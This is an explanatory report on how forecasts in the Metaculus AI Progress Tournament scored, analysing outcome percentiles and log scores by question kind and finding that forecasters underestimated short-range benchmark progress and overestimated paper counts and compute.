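# Results of the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament: how the forecasts scored and which way they erred

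## The tournament, its questions and how bias was measured

Forecasting AI Progress was a public competition on Metaculus, a website whose users put probabilities on future events. Between December 2020 and the spring of 2021, entrants forecast scores on AI tests, computing power, counts of research papers and economic figures for dates from about six months to more than six years ahead. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that lists the risks of advanced AI among its areas of work, had commissioned the forecasts in 2019.

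The main account of how the forecasts turned out, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), comes from the tournament's funder. It analyses the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, meaning that Metaculus had fixed an official answer. Prieto's main reading was that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks (fixed tests that give each AI system a score) and overestimated most of the rest. Prieto also warned that nobody else had thoroughly vetted the results.

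### Design and dates

According to its home page, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), the tournament aimed to gather a very large set of AI forecasts over many time frames, train models to combine them well, and use the result to map the future of AI. Metaculus put up $50,000 in prizes.

The tournament had three rounds of about 30 questions each. The Maximum Likelihood Round looked 6 months ahead and paid $7,000 to its five best forecasters. The Hill Climbing Round looked 12 months ahead and paid $9,000, and the Deep Learning Round looked 24 months ahead and paid $7,500. Another $20,000 went to the five best forecasters across all three rounds, and $6,500 went to the best essays on AI's long-term future.

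Metaculus required anyone who wanted a forecasting prize to answer every question in the round, so serious entrants could not pick only the subjects they knew. They could revise each answer as often as they liked. Metaculus averaged each forecaster's score over the time a question was open, which rewarded early forecasts and prompt updates. The requirement to answer everything did not apply to the many forecasters who ignored the prizes. The Deep Learning leaderboard in Metaculus' *Contests* lists 76 people, of whom 25 forecast on all 26 of the questions counted there; many of the others answered just one. The crowd was probably a core of a few dozen regulars plus a changing group of occasional forecasters.

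Each round also included questions about much later dates, such as how many papers on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) would appear by the start of 2031. These did not count for prizes, since their answers would arrive long after Metaculus had paid out, but entrants still had to forecast on them. The organisers explained on a second page of Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* that they wanted forecasts over many time frames to see how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead. These long-range questions are one reason 42 of the 111 questions had no usable answer by June 2023.

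The tournament was commissioned in 2019, and forecasting began in December 2020. Each round took forecasts for about two months, and the last round closed in mid-April 2021. The answers to the three rounds' main questions came due around June 2021, January 2022 and February 2023. The home page gives an end date of 1 May 2023, two years after the prize forecasting stopped. A Metaculus FAQ excludes from scoring any question that runs past about mid-February 2022. That date cannot be right, because one round's questions looked 24 months ahead from February 2021, and "2022" is probably a slip for 2023.

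Open Philanthropy also paid for a parallel contest on Hypermind, another forecasting platform. According to ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*, the contest had 26 questions on similar themes and ran from February to April 2021. Metaculus barred its own entrants from entering it. Prieto's analysis leaves out the Hypermind forecasts, so everything below concerns only Metaculus.

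### The 69 resolved questions

Prieto sorts the questions into four kinds. The largest group has 32 questions about benchmarks. A typical one asked for the state of the art on ImageNet in January 2022, meaning the best score any system had achieved. ImageNet tests whether a system can name what a photograph shows. Other benchmarks covered finding objects in images, answering questions about a passage of text, and playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

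Seventeen questions asked how many papers in some field were on arXiv, the online archive where researchers post their work, often before a journal publishes it. One covered reinforcement learning between 14 December 2020 and 14 June 2021, and the answer was 1,590. The question's page on Metaculus (2020) shows that the community prediction, a simple combination of users' forecasts, was 1,748. The Metaculus prediction, the site's own weighted combination, had a median of 1,700. Prieto's analysis uses the Metaculus prediction as it stood when the question closed.

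Ten questions concerned compute, the computing power available for AI or used in it. Two were about the largest amount ever used to train an AI system, measured in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Others were about graphics chip prices and TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest publicly listed supercomputers.

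The last ten questions were economic. One asked what share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would consist of information technology and communications firms in June 2021. The median forecast was 39.20%, and the actual share was 39.16%.

None of the 69 questions is about the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable values that training sets), although descriptions of the tournament sometimes list model size among its subjects. Metaculus did have a question on this, *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020), but it opened in June 2020, half a year before the tournament, and looks ahead to 2030. The closest questions in the resolved set are about compute, which measures the work of training a model rather than the model's size.

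### The outcome percentile

Each forecast on these questions was a probability distribution over possible answers. To measure whether a forecast was too low, Prieto calculated the total probability it had placed on the true answer or anything below it. This cumulative probability, expressed out of 100, is the outcome percentile.

For example, 48 people forecast on Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be*, which used top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a system's first guess is correct. Their combined forecast had a median of 86.91% and a 75th percentile of 87.58%. The actual figure was 88.30%. The forecast had put 92% of its probability at or below that figure, so the outcome percentile is 92. Progress was faster than the forecasters expected.

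The miss was only about 1.4 percentage points, but the percentile measures an outcome against the forecast's own spread, and this forecast was narrow. When a forecast is wide, a large miss can produce an unremarkable percentile. For the largest amount of training compute by February 2023, the median forecast was 1.8 times the true figure, yet the outcome fell at the 29th percentile. The percentile also does not measure accuracy, for which Prieto used a separate log score.

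On some benchmarks, lower numbers are better. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a language model predicts the next word in a text. On the One Billion Word benchmark, the median forecast for January 2022 was a perplexity of 21.46. The result was better, at 20.25, but it lies at the 8th percentile of the raw forecast. For such questions, Prieto therefore subtracted the percentile from 100, so that a figure above 50 always means faster progress than expected. Here that gives 92, the same as for ImageNet.

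If a forecaster's probabilities are right, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. This follows from what a percentile is. An outcome should land below the forecast's 10th percentile one time in ten, between the 10th and the 20th one time in ten, and so on up. In symbols, if the outcome X really follows the forecast's cumulative distribution F, and F is continuous, then for any u between 0 and 1

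P(F(X) ≤ u) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = u,

which is the definition of an even spread. A forecaster who keeps expecting too little progress will see outcomes pile up near 100, and one who keeps expecting too much will see them pile up near 0. An even spread does require more than a lack of bias, however. Forecasts that are merely too narrow push outcomes towards both ends at once, and the average can still be 50. For the direction of error, the average percentile is the more useful figure.

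### The pooled result and the four kinds

Prieto first pooled all 69 percentiles and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between the observed spread and an even one to judge whether chance could easily produce it. The difference was not significant, and Prieto concluded that the pooled percentiles showed no evidence of bias.

The individual percentiles, which Prieto published with the analysis, show that the test came close to rejecting an even spread. Twelve of the 69 outcomes, or 17%, lie at or below the 4th percentile, where an even spread would put 4%. This is the widest gap, at about 13 points. With 69 questions, it would have to be roughly 16 points for the test to reject an even spread at the usual 5% level.

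Pooling the questions also hides a difference between benchmark questions and the other three kinds. All 17 outcomes at the 70th percentile or higher come from benchmark questions. Of the 25 outcomes at or below the 25th percentile, 20 come from the other three kinds. Errors in opposite directions cancel when pooled, so the combined results look roughly even.

The means and 95% t-intervals in this table were calculated for this report from Prieto's published percentiles. An interval is wider when the percentiles vary more and narrower when there are more of them. For the 32 benchmark questions, the mean is 62.9 and the standard deviation is 31.4, which gives an interval of 62.9 ± 11.3. "Measures" counts the distinct things forecast, since many questions cover the same thing at different dates.

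| Kind of question | Questions | Measures | Mean outcome percentile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 13 | 63 | 52 to 74 |
| Papers on arXiv | 17 | 6 | 23 | 13 to 32 |
| Compute | 10 | 5 | 24 | 8 to 40 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 6 | 37 | 21 to 54 |
| All | 69 | 30 | 44 | 36 to 51 |

Benchmark outcomes exceeded the forecasts on average, while paper counts and compute fell well short of them. Economic outcomes were also low, but their interval includes 50, so they are compatible with no bias. These figures agree with Prieto's description, in which the benchmark interval does not overlap those for papers and compute and overlaps the economic one by 2 points. Prieto also ran a regression with benchmarks as the baseline, and outcomes of each other kind were significantly lower relative to the forecasts, with p-values under 0.01.

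The intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the questions as independent. The three questions on COCO, a test of finding objects in images, came out at 97, 93 and 78, which looks more like one surprise that lasted two years than three separate ones.

A few of the underlying entries are also doubtful. For the largest training run by January 2022, the published percentile is 12, but the outcome of 13,542 petaFLOPS-days lies between the forecast's 25th percentile (8,407) and its median (16,229). The outcome also falls between the 25th percentile and the median of the community forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*. The correct percentile must be between 25 and 50, which would raise the compute mean to between 25.5 and 28 and leave its interval below 50.

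The benchmark figure is more sensitive to problems in the data. On two June 2021 questions, about the language tests WikiText-103 and WikiSQL, the published percentile is 50 even though the outcome falls just outside the middle half of the forecast, on the side of slower progress. Both forecasts were concentrated within a few hundredths of the outcome, so rounding could explain the mismatch. Using the quartiles instead would put both percentiles between 0 and 25, which would lower the benchmark mean to 60 or 61 and the bottom of its interval to just under 50, or lower. Metaculus has also changed at least one answer. Its question *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021) now shows 121.13 for January 2022, while Prieto's data have 123.71. The lower figure would move that outcome from just above the median forecast to below it.

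Two entries for Montezuma's Revenge instead lower the benchmark mean, which rises to 67 without them. The answer was at the very bottom of the range that Metaculus allowed, so the percentile was bound to be about 0. None of these choices reverses the direction of the bias for any kind of question, but the finding that forecasters were too cautious about benchmarks holds by a much smaller margin than the finding that they expected too many papers.

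## Did the forecasts beat chance?

On average, the forecasts beat chance. Prieto measured their accuracy with the log score and found that they did better than a flat guess on about 70% of the 69 resolved questions. The average margin was modest, though, and on benchmark questions nearly all of it came from four questions where the best benchmark score had hardly changed.

### How the log score works

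The log score compares two forecasts at the true answer: the one that forecasters made, and a uniform one that spreads its probability evenly over every answer Metaculus allowed. If f is the forecast's probability density, x is the outcome and the allowed answers run from a to b, then

score = log₂( f(x) / u ), where u = 1 / (b − a).

A score of 0 means the forecast did only as well as the uniform forecast. Each point above zero doubles the density the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and each point below halves it. The tournament's mean score of 0.70 therefore corresponds to about 1.6 times the uniform density. The worst score, −8.07, corresponds to about 1/270 of the uniform density and came from a question about how much graphics-chip performance a dollar would buy in June 2021.

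Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the log score is "proper", which means that forecasters score best on average by stating what they believe. But the score depends only on the forecast's density at the exact outcome, so a forecast can score well even when most of its probability is far from that outcome. On the question about the top Montezuma's Revenge score in February 2023, the median forecast was about 1.48 million and the official answer was 43,791. The forecast still scored 5.34, which means its density at the answer was about 40 times that of a uniform forecast, because it also had a narrow peak at the bottom of the range, where the answer was.

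### What drives the average

Prieto reports a mean score of 0.701 and a median of 0.868, with the middle half of the scores between −0.165 and 1.502. If the 69 questions were independent, the 95% interval for the mean would run from 0.18 to 1.22. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the positive average, although related questions make the real uncertainty larger. The mean for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus (those that ask for a number or a date) was much higher, at 2.17, which corresponds to 4.5 times the uniform density.

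Averaging the published scores by kind of question gives a less even picture:

| Kind of question | Questions | Mean log score | Median log score | Worse than uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 13 |
| Papers on arXiv | 17 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 3 |
| Compute | 10 | −0.60 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 1.21 | 1.70 | 2 |
| All | 69 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 21 |

Two questions about graphics-card prices, which scored −8.07 and −5.67, account for the negative average on compute questions. The other eight compute questions average 0.97. Excluding the two price questions raises the mean for the whole tournament to 0.93.

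By contrast, a few high scores pull the benchmark average up. Four of the 32 scores are above 5: the two for Montezuma's Revenge, and those for the language tests WikiText-103 and WikiSQL in June 2021. In all four cases, the forecast had a tall, narrow peak at or near the existing record, and the record hardly changed. The other 28 benchmark scores average 0.04, almost exactly what a uniform forecast would get, and 13 of them are below zero.

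Forecasters deserve some credit for recognising that a record would stand, but the same prediction failed badly on the object-detection test COCO in June 2021. They put most of their probability close to the existing record, and a better system appeared. The forecast scored −2.61, which means it gave the actual result about a sixth of the density that a uniform forecast would have. Across the benchmarks, a few very successful forecasts of no change offset many unsuccessful narrow forecasts.

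Both exclusions are choices made after seeing the results, and they shift the scores in opposite directions. Dropping all six questions leaves a mean of 0.60 and a median of 0.82, close to the original values, so the overall result is fairly robust. The benchmark result is not.

The table also shows that biased forecasts can still score well. Forecasters overestimated the number of papers in most cases, yet these forecasts scored better on average than their benchmark forecasts. The paper estimates were usually in roughly the right part of a wide range, which is enough to beat a uniform forecast.

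### Was the margin narrow?

Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" and did worse in this tournament than on its continuous questions generally, despite the prize money. Prieto suggested that the tournament questions might be inherently harder, or might have attracted less effort or weaker forecasters.

Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, raised two objections in the comments under the analysis. One was that the 70% figure invites misunderstanding, because even a perfect forecast will often score worse than a uniform one. His example was the sum of two fair dice. There are 11 possible sums, so a uniform forecast gives each of them 1/11, or about 9.1%. The correct probabilities are:

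| Sum | Correct probability of each | Against uniform (9.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 12 | 2.8% | lower |
| 3 or 11 | 5.6% | lower |
| 4 or 10 | 8.3% | lower |
| 5 or 9 | 11.1% | higher |
| 6 or 8 | 13.9% | higher |
| 7 | 16.7% | higher |

A perfect forecast of the sum of two dice gives each total its true probability. It scores better than a forecast that gives every total the same probability only when the sum is between 5 and 9, which happens for 24 of the 36 equally likely rolls, or about 67%. Nobody could do better without knowing how the dice would land, but that share of positive scores is still lower than the tournament's 70%.

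The perfect dice forecast has an average log score of only about 0.19, well below the tournament's 0.70. Dice sums are hard to predict, so even knowing the exact odds gains little over a uniform guess. A low average can come from poor forecasting or from an unpredictable subject, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

Prieto liked the example but drew a different lesson from it. Someone who knows the dice are fair can start from a better forecast than a uniform one, and should be judged against that better forecast. Prieto had assumed that a uniform forecast (or one uniform on a logarithmic scale) was the best starting point available for the tournament's questions. Metaculus uses the same baseline for its own scores.

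That assumption is doubtful for many of the questions. Most benchmarks had a known current record and several years of history, and the archive's past paper counts were public. A forecaster could have extended the trend or assumed no change, and either forecast would probably have been harder to beat than a uniform one. So Mühlbacher is right that 70% does not indicate poor forecasting, but beating a uniform forecast is weak evidence of skill. A comparison with simple trend lines would be more informative, but Prieto's analysis does not include one.

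Mühlbacher also objected to the comparison with 2.17. Prieto scored each forecast as it stood when its question closed. Mühlbacher said that Metaculus questions rarely close more than a year before the answer is known, but that many of the tournament questions did. In the published data, 32 of the 69 closed over a year before the date they asked about, and 23 of those closed at least 22 months before. Forecasters have an advantage when they can update until shortly before the answer is known. Mühlbacher thought it would be fairer to average each score over the time its question was open, though he expected the results to be qualitatively similar.

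Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat if the usual gap on the site is much shorter than a year, but had not checked whether it is. The comparison also depends on the range of allowed answers. Doubling that range halves the uniform density, so the same forecast gains a full point without becoming more accurate. Unless Metaculus set equally generous ranges for AI questions and for everything else, some of the difference between 0.70 and 2.17 may come from the ranges rather than the accuracy of the forecasts.

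### Time, crowd size and an earlier series

Prieto found that scores did not fall as the horizon grew, with or without an adjustment for the kind of question. The horizon is the time between a question's close and the date it concerns, and scores should fall as it grows if a long wait makes forecasting harder. The 23 questions with horizons of 22 months or more averaged 0.73, compared with 0.69 for the rest.

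This does little to answer Mühlbacher. Prieto's 95% interval for the effect of horizon runs from −0.002 to 0.002 points a day. Over the 550 days between a four-month horizon and a 22-month one, that allows a change of up to 1.1 points in either direction, which is more than a doubling or halving of the density. Both graphics-card questions also had horizons under a year. Without them, the average for the shorter questions rises to 1.03, and the longer questions look somewhat harder.

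The number of forecasters did not predict accuracy either, nor did the number of forecasts. Prieto noted that this conflicts slightly with research on the wisdom of crowds, which generally finds that larger groups do better. But every question had at least about 25 forecasters, and Prieto thought adding more people had probably stopped helping by that point.

An earlier set of AI questions produced better scores. Metaculus ran them in late 2019 and early 2020 on a separate part of its site, with forecasts from a mix of its top performers and AI safety experts. When Prieto analyzed the results, 34 questions had resolved, of which 23 were yes-or-no and 11 were continuous. The mean log score on the continuous questions was 1.766, which corresponds to a density 3.4 times that of a uniform forecast. Prieto found no evidence of bias in either direction, and only very weak evidence that the yes-or-no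 forecasts were too cautious.

Eleven questions are too few to show that a selected group beats an open contest with prizes. If scores on those questions varied as much as the tournament's did (a standard deviation of 2.2), a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The two sets also contained different questions, so any real difference could come from the subjects or the allowed ranges instead of the forecasters.

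### Metaculus's wider record on AI

The argument about chance had begun a few months before Prieto's analysis, over yes-or-no questions. The usual measure for these is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

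In *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions*, Grilo (March 2023) reported that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, against 0.126 for all questions. Grilo called the AI result close to random. A forecaster who gave every question in the category a 36.5% chance, the share that turned out to be "yes", would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community prediction, though nobody could have known that share in advance. The Metaculus prediction did much better in the same category, at 0.168. Grilo also found that, among 33 AI questions, those with more forecasts tended to have worse scores, although the link was not statistically significant.

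Metaculus (2023) replied in May with a review, co-written with Mühlbacher, of all its resolved AI questions. Metaculus objected that Grilo's figure covered only some of its AI questions. Across all 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus prediction 0.182.

Metaculus argued that 0.207 is not "near chance", using the same kind of reasoning as in the dice example. If an event's true probability is p, a forecaster who knows p will average a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were correct, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

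This suggests that the crowd's confidence was about right. It is weaker evidence that the crowd knew much, since someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is also perfectly calibrated. The community's squared error was 17% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast, and the Metaculus prediction's was 27% lower. Both improvements are small compared with the site's record on other subjects.

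The review's 88 continuous questions are closer to the tournament and probably include many of its questions, since the tournament was one of the categories Metaculus searched. The review scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect averages the Brier score over every possible threshold ("will the answer be below 10?", "below 11?" and so on). Lower is again better. The community prediction scored 0.096 and the Metaculus prediction 0.103, while a uniform forecast would have scored 0.172. Metaculus put the probability that the advantage over a uniform forecast was due to luck at under 0.1%.

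The two measures treat near misses differently, so an error about 40% smaller than the uniform forecast's can sound more impressive than Prieto's "narrowly" without contradicting it. A narrow forecast that just misses loses little under the review's score, which depends on how close the forecast was, but it can lose a lot under the log score. Many benchmark forecasts were narrow and just missed.

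Prieto scored the Metaculus prediction, but the simpler community prediction might well have beaten the uniform baseline by more. In a reply to a comment on the review, one of its authors noted that the community prediction had a better log score than the Metaculus prediction on continuous AI questions. The Metaculus prediction adjusts the crowd's combined view towards greater confidence, to correct for people's usual caution. On the worst-scoring AI questions, the crowd was already overconfident, so the adjustment made the scores worse.

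## Did forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks?

Forecasters clearly underestimated progress for dates a few months away but, on average, not for dates about two years away. Prieto's overall result combines both sets of forecasts, and it is sensitive to how one treats a few benchmarks whose records stopped improving.

### The case for an underestimate

Of the 32 benchmark outcomes, 15 landed in the top quarter of the forecast, meaning that the forecast gave a result at least that good no more than a 25% chance. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about 8 would have landed there. If the questions were independent, 15 or more would do so by luck less than 1% of the time.

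The table gives the median forecast, the official answer and, in brackets, the outcome percentile. A percentile above 50 means progress was faster than expected. Lower scores are better on One Billion Word and WikiText-103.

| Measure | June 2021 | January 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (finding objects) | 57.36 → 58.70 (97) | 58.86 → 63.30 (93) | 63.49 → 65.40 (78) |
| PASCAL-Context (labelling every pixel) | 58.95 → 60.50 (95) | – | 63.56 → 68.87 (92) |
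| Cityscapes (the same, for street scenes) | 83.34 → 84.30 (96) | 83.41 → 84.40 (89) | 84.00 → 84.40 (61) |
| ImageNet (naming what a photo shows) | 86.53 → 86.78 (83) | 86.91 → 88.30 (92) | – |
| miniImageNet (the same, from one example) | 82.97 → 84.81 (85) | 83.71 → 84.81 (70) | 89.93 → 86.11 (20) |
| Image Classification Performance Index | 115.47 → 120.87 (96) | 123.46 → 123.71 (53) | 130.87 → 128.94 (40) |
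| Object Detection Performance Index | 122.29 → 121.81 (51) | 126.96 → 125.77 (41) | 134.28 → 135.27 (55) |
| One Billion Word (predicting text) | – | 21.46 → 20.25 (92) | 21.22 → 20.25 (79) |
| WikiText-103 (predicting text) | 15.76 → 15.79 (50) | 15.71 → 14.80 (88) | 15.73 → 14.80 (82) |
| SQuAD2.0 (questions about a passage) | 90.74 → 90.94 (88) | 91.05 → 90.94 (35) | 91.85 → 90.94 (11) |
| SuperGLUE (mixed language tasks) | 90.40 → 90.40 (51) | – | – |
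| WikiSQL (turning questions into database queries) | 87.83 → 87.80 (50) | – | 91.60 → 87.80 (0) |
| Montezuma's Revenge (Atari game) | – | 45,357 → 43,791 (0) | 1,483,982 → 43,791 (0) |
| Mean percentile | 77 | 65 | 47 |

On COCO, a system draws boxes around the objects in a picture and is scored on how accurately it places and labels them. For January 2022, the middle half of the forecast ran from 57.59 to 62.07, with a median of 58.86. The actual score was 63.30, more than four points above the median. Prieto saw no obvious jump in the record between 2021 and 2022 and was not sure why forecasters had expected such a low score.

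The PASCAL-Context forecast for June 2021 was much narrower. Its middle half ran from 58.94 to 59.01. The answer was 60.50, about 1.5 points higher, a miss some 22 times the width of that range. Prieto thinks forecasters anchored on the current record as time passed without a new result. After the question closed, a new system beat the record by an amount in line with the trend over several years.

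On the June 2021 COCO question, too, the paper that beat the record came out about a month after forecasting closed. On the Image Classification Performance Index, a composite score defined for the tournament, the first forecasts were fairly close to the eventual answer, but forecasters then lowered them, presumably because they saw no progress. Prieto also noted that results cluster around large conferences, so a quiet period is weak evidence about the months that follow.

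The quiet spell was weak evidence that no new record would come soon. Suppose new records arrive at random, once every six months on average. The chance of none in a two-month forecasting window is e^(−2/6), or about 72%, and the chance of at least one in the next four months is 1 − e^(−4/6), or about 49%. A forecaster who sees two quiet months and puts nearly all the probability on "no change" over the next four is far too confident.

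Some of the 15 surprises are less clear-cut. On Cityscapes, the crowd's forecast for June 2021 stayed below the record already listed on Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best results, the whole time the question was open. Prieto could not explain this. Forecasters may have misjudged the existing record rather than future progress. On WikiText-103, the question's fine print excluded some models on the public list because of how they were trained, so forecasters struggled to identify the eligible record.

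The simpler community prediction was also too low, so the site's weighting formula did not create the bias. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021), the community forecast 62.8 for February 2023, and the answer was 65.4. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on semantic segmentation on Cityscapes be* (2021), it forecast 83.7 for January 2022, and the answer was 84.4. The community's ImageNet forecast for June 2021 was much closer, at 86.6 against an answer of 86.78, according to the question's Metaculus page.

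### Counting each benchmark once

The interval of 52 to 74 for the benchmark mean assumes that all 32 questions are independent, although they cover only 13 measures. One new record on WikiText-103 produced two of the 15 surprises, because 14.80 was the answer for both January 2022 and February 2023. A single record on One Billion Word also produced two surprises.

A stricter method is to average the percentiles within each measure and treat the 13 averages as the data. The mean barely changes, to 62, but the interval widens to between 45 and 79, which includes 50. Leaving out the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the question's range forced the percentile to zero, gives a mean of 67 and an interval of 53 to 81. So the evidence for an overall underestimate is moderate, and by this method it passes the usual threshold only if that game is excluded.

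The official answer for the Image Classification Performance Index in June 2021 has also changed, like the one for January 2022. Metaculus now shows 118.29 for June, where Prieto's data have 120.87. Both answers are lower by exactly 2.58, which looks like one correction to the index rather than two separate mistakes. Even with the lower figure, the June outcome is above the forecast's 75th percentile of 117.09, so the count of 15 stands.

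### The underestimate shrinks with distance

Prieto's published percentiles average 77 for June 2021 (95% interval 62 to 91), 65 for January 2022 (42 to 88) and 47 for February 2023 (24 to 70). The intervals again assume that the questions are independent, and only the one for June 2021 excludes 50.

Forecasting closed about four, ten and 22 months before these dates. Prieto's data list a wait of just over a year for nine of the January 2022 questions, but that wait appears to run until Metaculus recorded the answer. The Cityscapes question, for instance, closed on 13 March 2021, and Metaculus recorded its answer on 22 March 2022. So 23 of the tournament's 69 resolved questions closed more than a year before the date they asked about, not the 32 implied by the listed waits.

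The decline also appears in the seven measures that have questions for all three dates, whose mean percentiles are 80, 67 and 50. The small changes in the set of benchmarks from date to date therefore did not cause the decline by themselves. The seven don't include Montezuma's Revenge or WikiSQL.

Anchoring on the current record seems to explain the short-range misses well, but it doesn't fit the long-range forecasts, most of which had moved well away from that record. On COCO, forecasters expected that the record would still stand in June 2021, four months ahead, and the middle half of the forecast was 0.29 points wide. For February 2023, two years ahead, the median was about six points higher and the middle half was 5.27 points wide.

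The two-year forecasts showed no net underestimate, but not all of them were close. Of the 11 outcomes for February 2023, four were at or above the 78th percentile of the forecast and four were at or below the 20th.

### Records that stopped moving

SQuAD2.0 measures how often a system's answer to a question about a passage exactly matches an accepted one. The official result was 90.94 in June 2021, January 2022 and February 2023. The median forecast was below that for the first date (90.74), slightly above it for the second (91.05) and well above it for the third (91.85).

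The WikiSQL score stayed at 87.80 from June 2021 to February 2023, while the median forecast for the later date was 91.60. The largest miss in relative terms was on Montezuma's Revenge, where the question counted only systems with no built-in knowledge of the game. The median forecast for February 2023 was about 1.48 million points, about 34 times the actual result of 43,791.

That answer was also the lowest value Metaculus allowed, which is why both percentiles are zero. Forecasters judged the January 2022 question fairly well, placing much of their probability just above the existing record. The 2023 forecast was a real overestimate, because more than half of its probability was on scores far higher than the outcome. Prieto noted a milder version of the same problem on the 2023 WikiSQL question. Removing all three questions raises the benchmark mean from 63 to 69, and the mean for February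 2023 from 47 to 58.

Nine measures had questions for both January 2022 and February 2023, and on five of them the record did not change over those 13 months.

It seems more likely that researchers had lost interest in SQuAD2.0 and WikiSQL than that language models had stopped improving. The SQuAD2.0 record did not change between the two dates, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period, in November 2022. A system already scoring 91% has little left to gain, so a researcher with a new model has more reason to report results on a harder test. For Montezuma's Revenge, the data could reflect either lost interest or slower AI progress.

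The wording of the questions may also have kept some official records lower. Several of the February 2023 questions, including those on Cityscapes, WikiText-103 and One Billion Word, counted only models "not trained on extra data", which excluded systems trained on large outside collections of text or images.

Forecasters answering a benchmark question thus have to predict both how capable AI will be and whether anyone will demonstrate it on that test under the question's rules. For judging capability, the February 2023 mean of 47 is probably too low, though perhaps only modestly. The mean for that date is 57 on the five measures whose records kept moving (COCO, PASCAL-Context, miniImageNet and the two indices), and choosing those five after seeing the results biases that figure upward.

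### Would the bias last?

Mühlbacher also asked Prieto how likely the benchmark result was to be a statistical artefact, and whether new questions would show the same bias. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. That seems reasonable, given that the average is clearly above 50 but rests on 13 measures, some with doubtful answers.

Prieto gave no numerical estimate of future bias but thought the bias might not continue. Forecasters might have learned to expect faster progress, or AI progress might slow down. Prieto would not have bet on a slowdown but thought forecasters had already begun to learn. A few days later, in August 2023, Metaculus opened a question on how much its community prediction would continue to underestimate benchmark progress.

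Forecasters overestimated progress on one tournament question that resolved later. The Metaculus community forecast was 88.1 for miniImageNet in December 2024, but the answer was 86.11, the same as in February 2023. This is another record that had stalled, so the result is only weak evidence about whether forecasters have become too optimistic about AI itself.

Metaculus' long-range question about ImageNet accuracy (2020) is scheduled to resolve on 13 December 2026, and the community forecast is about 93.7%. For miniImageNet, the version of the question that excludes extra training data had a community median of 91.04 in about September 2024, nearly five points above the last official record.

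Forecasters may have greatly overestimated progress on the Image Classification Performance Index. The Metaculus community's median forecast for December 2026 is 204, and the middle half of the forecast runs from 176 to 247. In Prieto's data, the index rose from 120.87 to 128.94 in the 20 months to February 2023. At that pace it would reach about 147 by the end of 2026. To reach the median forecast, it would have to rise four times as fast.

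### Other forecasts of AI progress

Earlier and later forecasts do not all err in the same direction. Prieto cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. The review included 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 of these would resolve "yes", and 11 did. On the 16 questions with numerical answers, progress was faster than predicted on eight and slower on eight, but only two outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution. The tournament's benchmark forecasts were also often too narrow, with 10 of 32 outcomes in the middle half, where 16 would be expected.

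A later tournament gives much stronger evidence of underestimation. Between June and October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects concerned and some "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

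| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four misses are large and in the same direction. They concern the abilities of language models, where progress after 2022 was fastest, whereas most of the Metaculus benchmarks tested vision. Across all 38 questions, including those on climate and other subjects, individual forecasters beat neither of two simple rules: assume no change, or extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the group's median forecast beat the no-change rule, but the median did not beat the trend rule.

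Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030:

| Benchmark | Record at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
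| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

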